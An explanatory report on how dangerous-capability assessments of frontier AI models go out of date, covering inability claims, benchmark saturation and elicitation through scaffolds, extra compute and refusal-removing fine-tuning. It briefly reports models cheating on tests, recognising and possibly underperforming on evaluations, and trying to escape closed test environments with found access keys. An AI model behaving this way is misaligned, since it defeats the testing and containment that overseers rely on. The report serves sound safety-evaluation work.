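# How long assessments of dangerous AI capabilities stay valid as models change

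## What does a dangerous-capability assessment claim, and which claims last?

A dangerous-capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm. These assessments cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI systems that act or do research with little human control. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR also test many of these models.

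Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Developers usually turn this idea into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards should begin. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones.

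Each assessment describes a particular model, and models do not stay current for long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, appeared on September 1, 2026. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced the model's replacement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

Question sets are the quickest evidence to gather. One that Anthropic uses, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts average 0.22 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

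Agent tasks give a model tools and a long job, such as finding flaws in real software. Testers often summarize the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a set probability, usually 50%. They measure a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

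In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

All of this evidence depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal can be mistaken for inability. Anthropic therefore runs some of its biology tests on a version of the model without the safety training.

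### From a score to a decision

An assessment is a chain of inferences, and the September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 has all the usual links.

1. A score under given conditions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable.
2. A claim about what the model can do. Taking these scores with the rest of the evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, and chose to treat it as though it does.
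3. A claim about risk. With filters, monitoring and protection against theft in place, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known weapons to be low but not negligible.
4. A decision. Anthropic released a version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, Fable 5.1, to everyone, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

Inferring a model's ability from its test score requires the most assumptions when the conclusion is reassuring. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the conditions a developer must meet to conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Any model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to carry out the harmful plan. The model must fail even after developers train it on those tasks, and the training must bring out what the model can really do. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it during use, and the testers must be roughly as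 good at inventing harmful strategies as the people they worry about. A new model has no score yet, so there is nothing to infer its ability from. If an existing model gets a new tool, its old score is still accurate but no longer measures what the model can do with that tool.

The same ability can pose a different risk when conditions outside the model change. In Musheno's account, each would-be attacker has some of the money, materials, expertise and access that an attack requires. A model supplies some of what is missing, and the risk depends on how much the attacker still lacks. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing multi-stage work. How hard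 it is to turn a written protocol into a virus depends on things outside the model, such as whether companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. If that screening lapsed, the risk would rise even if the model's assessment scores stayed the same.

The meaning of "help" depends on which other tools a model is compared with. Musheno would compare it with the tools an attacker already has. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measured help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Neither baseline is clearly right. With a moving baseline, an assessment counts only what each new model adds to the last, so a long run of small additions could pass without alarm. A fixed baseline keeps results comparable across generations, but they become less informative about what releasing a particular model would change.

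Developers do not always state how they infer risk from a model's abilities. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes OpenAI on this point over o3, a model from 2025. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that scores on the fourth were nearing the ceiling. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it. Without that explanation, nobody can check whether the reasoning still holds for the next model.

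The last step, from risk to decision, depends on the wording of a threshold, which also changes. In April 2026 Anthropic defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" capable groups make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. It conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, and said it would probably revise the text. By September the definition required a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic found Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April and Mythos 5.1 below it in September, but under different definitions.

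### Why "can" outlasts "cannot"

Suppose S(m, e) means that model m succeeds at a dangerous task when testers use elicitation method e. Then the two possible findings have different logical forms:

- "m can do it" means that S(m, e) is true for at least one e.
- "m cannot do it" means that S(m, e) is false for every e that a realistic attacker might use.

One genuine success permanently establishes that a model has a capability. A failure shows only that the testers' method did not work, so a better method found later can overturn the claim that the model lacks the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats tests as able to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the harmless example of GPT-4, which appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers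 gave it suitable scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.

Neither formula covers the next model. In practice, developers build models in such a way that a successor can usually do whatever its predecessor could, so a finding that a model has a dangerous capability usually holds for the next one. An inability claim concludes that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This kind of claim is less likely to last, since developers are trying to make the next model more capable.

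Some inability claims are less fragile than others. The UK's AI Security Institute considers them good arguments for models of low enough ability, but holds that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. A few rest on how a model works and need no test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio. Others are somewhat stronger because the harm would require more than one ability. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). Showing that the model lacked either was enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the company for being unusually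 explicit about what could defeat the argument. A successor with both abilities would defeat it, and stating this in advance tells later assessors what to look for.

Positive findings can also be wrong, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may cheat. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and are learning to recognise when someone is testing them. Cheating inflates a score, but a model that recognises a test could hold back and score lower, which is another reason to distrust a finding that a model cannot do something.

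Successors usually inherit abilities, but there are exceptions. Some new models are smaller or cheaper. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than the larger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Particular skills can also decline while general ability rises. Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier Claude models at designing DNA fragments that evade screening. Small reversals may be only noise. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not treat the difference as meaningful.

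A developer can also remove a skill on purpose, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to forget it. A finding that the old model had the skill then doesn't apply to the new one. Safeguards that only block a skill leave it in the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different filters, so a dangerous skill found in one is also available in the other to anyone who gets past the filters.

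### Three ways to age

In the simplest case, an assessment becomes outdated because the developer replaces the model. The old findings remain true, and useful for as long as people run the old model, but they no longer describe the most capable system available.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, when allowed thirty attempts at each. The company wrote that it could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress. Opus 4.6's score is still accurate, but researchers would learn almost nothing from the next model's score on the same test.

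The third possibility is that the same model becomes able to do more. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. If new methods let a model do something that testers said it could not do, their claim was, strictly speaking, never true. They had shown only that the model did not succeed with the methods they tried.

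### The 2025 forecast and what followed

In early 2025, developers mostly justified releasing their models by arguing that the models were unable to do dangerous things. That year, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Chan said developers would instead argue that a model cannot do dangerous things given how closely people are watching it. They would then need evidence that their safeguards work, and Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to supply it.

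In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its previous model had needed (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 required these safeguards, but it also had not established that the model was safely below the threshold for them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies doing much the same that year, after tests could not rule out that their models would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than showing that a model has it or lacks it, but it is enough to justify a precaution, so a developer can act without first proving the danger.

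The inability claim lasted for higher thresholds, but on thinner evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6, as it had of the previous model, that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the test scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the cutoff for ruling this out, so the company relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought sufficiently powerful scaffolding might bring it close. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would not dramatically speed up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

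OpenAI's claim about cybersecurity did not last as long. It had placed its earlier models at High, the level below Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Less than four weeks later, on September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies as its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

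Shlegeris was therefore right about the nearest thresholds but too early about the higher ones. Anthropic still places its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have reversed it. Mowshowitz also expects some model to make a sudden jump eventually, and doubts that this testing would detect it beforehand.

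## How quickly do new models outgrow the tests?

Ten weeks passed between Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 and its announcement of the next model, which is about normal for a leading developer. According to release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released a new numbered version every 56 days on average from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The gaps ranged from 28 to 98 days. Anthropic averaged 71 days between versions of its Opus model over a similar period. These averages understate assessors' workload because developers develop several lines of models at once. In the eight weeks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic also released Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

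Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators should review a finding about one version of a model whenever the developer deploys an updated version. At these intervals, that would mean five to seven reviews a year for each line. Testing takes up part of each interval, since measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 after its update of May 8, 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 later that month.

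### The measured rate of progress

A new version may be barely better than the last, so release dates alone don't show how fast a test goes out of date. METR's time horizon gives one measure of the pace. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. By November 2026, METR's figure was about 3.6 months, between the last two estimates.

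The answer depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Its January 2026 revision of the task set raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend line through the same models became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

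Another weak point is the estimate of how long each task takes a person. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors therefore matter more for a claim about one model than for a claim about the trend.

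Steady doubling of the time horizon also doesn't mean that tasks get harder at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models to re-estimate how difficult METR's tasks are for them. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tests made up of tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range would tend to become too easy for models at about the same time.

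Scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, have similarly begun to rise faster. The record rose by 6 points a year among older models, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, because an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated it to April 2024, months before the first of them came out. The same analysis found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

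At 14 points a year, the record rises by about two points in 56 days, but Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is five points wide. One release therefore often improves on the last by less than the error in measuring either, and the difference becomes clear only after several releases. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's o1, which beat the previous record by six points in December 2024.

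The pace may have picked up again. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind the estimate.

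*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes what these trends mean outside the tests. Naam compared horizons projected from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

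Naam's objection has little bearing on how quickly models outgrow tests, because that depends on how fast test scores rise, not on performance in real offices. But it matters a great deal for what we can conclude once a model outgrows a test. Most tests consist of tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, and a model can master these well before it can do the messier work they are supposed to represent.

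### Measuring saturation

Some tests still separate the best models after years of use, while others stop doing so within months. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based tests of AI models to find out why. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and tasks for agents, and most come from developers' own reports and highly cited papers.

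Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that any model appears able to reach. If the scores are close together but not near that level, the test has stagnated. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the rest.

They measure the bunching of scores with an index, S:

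- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = exp(−R²)

s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and n is the number of items in the test. R compares the actual gap with the standard error, SE, which is the size of gap that chance alone could easily produce. S runs from 0 to 1, and Akhtar and colleagues describe 0.7 or above as high saturation.

Suppose a test has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20], or about 0.095. Dividing the gap of 0.04 by this error gives an R of 0.42, so S is about 0.84, which is high. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, R would be 1.85 and S about 0.03.

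The unusual step is the square root of n. An ordinary standard error would use all 400 items. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the giants would otherwise dominate the results. The choice makes a large difference to individual scores:

| Best and fifth-best scores | S with √n, as in the study | S with all 400 items |
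|---|---|---|
| 92% and 88% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 92% and 70% | 0.03 | below 0.01 |

When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count, the tests kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index. The index is therefore good for judging which of two tests is more saturated, but less good for counting how many tests are saturated in total.

With that caution, 29 of the 60 tests had high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. Saturation was somewhat more common among older tests, affecting 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the features together. The 43% is probably the more important number for someone designing a new test, because being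 new gave a test only limited protection against saturation.

### Which designs last longer

The other consistent predictor was the number of items, with larger tests being less saturated. Part of this result follows from the formula, since a larger n produces a smaller standard error and so a lower S for the same scores. But the formula has a sound basis, because more items let a tester detect smaller differences between models.

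Tests written or selected by experts also held up better than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues mention two, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, that could still separate the top models after long exposure. This evidence is only suggestive, because the crowdsourced tests in the study were older on average and the researchers could not fully distinguish the effect of age from that of who wrote the questions.

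Keeping the test data hidden made no measurable difference to how long the tests lasted. This is surprising, since models that have seen the answers in training get inflated scores. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers can learn what a type of question looks like and train for it without seeing the hidden examples. However, only four of the 60 tests had hidden data, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hiding the answers still protects against memorization, even if it doesn't make the test last longer.

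Several other design features had no clear effect on saturation. Tests that required free-form answers became saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, so they had had less time to become saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing test items regularly, publishing the uncertainty in scores, and deciding in advance when to retire a test. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) add that fixed lists of tests in AI rules may be especially vulnerable because officials often cannot update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

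### Three tests that ran out

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath, lasted about fourteen months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The saturation mostly reflects the model's ability to do the mathematics in the test.

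One model scoring 97.6% on a test would not be enough to give the test a high score on Akhtar and colleagues' index, which also depends on the fifth-best model. If the fifth-best model is far behind, the test can still rank the weaker models, but it can no longer measure the best one, which usually matters most to an assessor of dangerous capabilities.

SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated checks on their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. Familiar problems inflate a model's score, while faulty checks lower it. Akhtar and colleagues use the case to show that scores can level off because of defects in a test, even while the models keep improving.

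Such defects are common enough that careful testers routinely look for them. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily cheat on.

METR's suite then had few tasks left that the newest models could not do, even after the January expansion. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5. The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

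The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about three and a half doublings. At the recent rates of 89 to 131 days per doubling, that is 11 to 16 months of progress. Anthropic had released the two models two and a half months apart. In May 2026, fourteen months after first publishing the method, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

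METR responded by writing longer and more open-ended tasks. It published new results in November 2026, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

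Open-ended tasks like these leave models more room to improve, but they cost more to run because people have to judge the answers. Models quickly outgrow METR's tests but cannot yet design good replacements, so METR's small staff still has to do that work.

### Outgrown cyber tests

AI models outgrew tests of hacking ability early. Anthropic stopped using its own tests to track progress in February 2026, and others had reached the same point before then. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company had judged public cyber tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Its AI agents had beaten all of them within four weeks.

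Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests are inadequate. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts. But a serious attacker could add both, so the result is more relevant to assessing danger than an unmodified model's score would be.

The older tests mostly consist of isolated problems, such as a staged hacking challenge or a flaw that developers had already fixed. A real intrusion requires many steps in a network that the attacker doesn't fully understand. In late June 2026 Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a replacement based on parts of a real attack. It tests whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges there and reach a restricted part of the network. Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar tests. The US government gave its agencies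 until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing the most capable models.

It is uncertain whether the replacements will last longer. They should be harder, and they are closer to the harm that assessors care about. Classifying the government's questions will stop developers from training on them. But if Akhtar and colleagues are right about hidden data, secrecy alone won't keep those tests useful for long.

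Slater thinks that even the newer tests cover only the basics, and that testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Models are also harder to contain in more realistic tests, because a test environment that is more like a live network gives them more ways out. Slater says models have tried to break out of Armadin's closed test environments using access keys they had found.

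### What is known about biology tests

Biology has no comparable record of models outgrowing one test after another, and developers' published results are mixed. Scores on at least one of the question sets that OpenAI used for o3 in 2025 were already close to the ceiling.

The Virology Capabilities Test is further from its limit. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score far above human experts on it, but well short of a perfect score. A test can still distinguish between models that outperform experts, as long as their scores differ by more than chance would explain.

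Mythos 5's 0.59 and Opus 5's 0.55 are close enough that the formula gives an S above 0.9 for any test with up to a thousand items. This only suggests what state the test is in, because the index is meant to use the best five models and these are two models from one company. If other leading models score about the same, the test has stagnated. The remaining questions may be difficult for current models, or some may have wrong or ambiguous answers, but the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

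Longer exercises leave more room for scores to rise, since plans made with Mythos 5.2 scored low on feasibility. But these exercises are slower and depend on expert judgement, so testers cannot repeat them as easily for every release. Like METR, biology assessors learn less and less about new models from the tests that are easy to repeat, and the more informative tests take far more work.

### What a saturated danger test can still show

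A test of a dangerous capability is still informative when models score near the maximum. If a model genuinely passes, its developer can no longer use failure on that test to argue that the model lacks the capability. The developer must instead show that the model lacks some harder skill, or that safeguards prevent its misuse.

The difficulty of the tasks affects what assessors can conclude about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Assessors often choose tasks that are easier than a real attack. A model that fails at these will probably fail at the whole attack, so failure is reassuring. If the model succeeds, assessors lose that reassurance but still don't know whether it could carry out the attack. Success is direct evidence of the dangerous capability only if the tasks are as demanding as the attack itself. Naam's comparison is a reason to be careful about assuming that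 they are, since models can do far better on tidy tasks than on real work.

Neither kind of test shows how far a model has gone past the threshold. Suppose a model solves all 40 tasks in a test. If each task is an independent sample of its type, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the model would solve at least 93% of similar tasks. But a model that can barely solve these 40 would get the same score as one that could solve tasks ten times as long.

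Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more than one threshold for the same kind of danger, and a test that saturates near the lower threshold cannot show how close a model is to the higher one. It also cannot show whether the next model is slightly or much more capable than the current one. A single release could make most of the progress that assessors had expected to take several, and the score on the old test would hardly change.

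Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a test with known faults as the worst case, because people may think a question is settled when it isn't. The two faults found in SWE-bench Verified would lead to different mistakes in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model has memorized the answers, the assessor may raise a false alarm. If the grading rejects correct answers, scores may level off below the danger threshold, and the assessor may conclude that models have stopped improving just short of it. The second mistake is more serious, because a developer could cite the plateau as evidence that its model lacks the capability.

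Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, though they too will eventually become too easy. Slater suggests also measuring how much effort or money a model needs to complete an attack. Both can keep falling after every leading model has begun to succeed, so they can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do. Cost also directly affects risk, because many more people can afford an attack that takes $100 of computing than one that takes $100,000.

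## Why can the verdict on an unchanged model change?

An attack can become cheaper or more likely to succeed without any new model. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same after release, but people keep finding better ways to use the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it can do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such methods add. They covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. These methods help on different tests, so they converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

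- C is the training compute of the original model.
- C′ is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the improved score.
- The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Most of the gains they studied were above 5, and many were above 20. For instance, Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools added about 0.1% to its training compute.

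Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, and a gain on one test doesn't make a model better at everything. Their point about cost probably matters more than any single figure. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much, so many more people can improve a model than can build one. Davidson and colleagues suggested adding a safety margin to allow for such improvements.

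### Prompts and repeated attempts

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download, and had no help from people or stronger models. The researchers tested it on 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students, where solving a challenge means finding a hidden piece of text.

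The original agent solved 58% of the challenges in a single attempt. The most effective improvement was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. This raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 80%.

Part of that gain comes from having several attempts instead of one. An attacker can retry freely when studying a copy of a program at home, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Still, rewriting the instructions worked better than repeating the attempt unchanged. A developer that gives a model many identical attempts, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 on Cybench, can therefore underestimate what an attacker would achieve.

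### Tools and scaffolds

A new scaffold can change which tools a model has, how it plans and what it remembers between steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied between scaffolds by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures.

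On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the two weaker Claude models did, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The simplest scaffold had different web tools, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tools from that of the planning, though an attacker could change both.

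Studies of programming have found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model 2.7%. The scaffold had more effect on the amount of computation used. One of the models, Kimi K3, needed twice as much per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a scaffold called OpenHands outperformed a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 with that model's successor.

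Some apparent gains also come from poor set-up. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% when its testers barely adapted it to the test and 73.4% when they adapted it fully. More broadly, it warns that few researchers check whether changing the scaffold alters a score more than rerunning the same one would.

A new scaffold will often make little difference to a competent assessment. But a small average effect is weak evidence about the effect of the best scaffold an attacker might find.

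### More computation per task

Letting a model work for longer can greatly change its test results. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write, to keep costs down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how raising this cap affects performance on hacking tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so using the larger budget had the same effect as about 13 months of progress at that pace.

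Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. One of AISI's simulated corporate networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a low cap hides more of their ability than of older models' ability.

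These budgets are affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs more than the last. But as token prices fall, an attack that was too expensive when the model was assessed can become practical with the same model.

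Extra computation raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The average score rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It rose by only 0.3 points on a medical test and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that already had a generous token budget. The FrontierMath gain comes from just 12 problems, so its size is very uncertain.

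Extra computation raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when they did not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback at once, because an attack either works or fails. Someone designing a biological weapon would usually need laboratory work to get it. Extra computation is therefore probably more likely to change a verdict about hacking than one about biology.

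### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, but an attacker can do it with few resources to a model someone else trained. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their hacking model on 33 of its own successful attempts, and it then did better on challenges it had not trained on.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained one version on biology and web browsing and another on hacking.

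The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it was more capable. The hacking version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level challenges changed by less than the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these hacking tests, so removing refusals revealed no hidden ability. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which a little specialised training did not fix.

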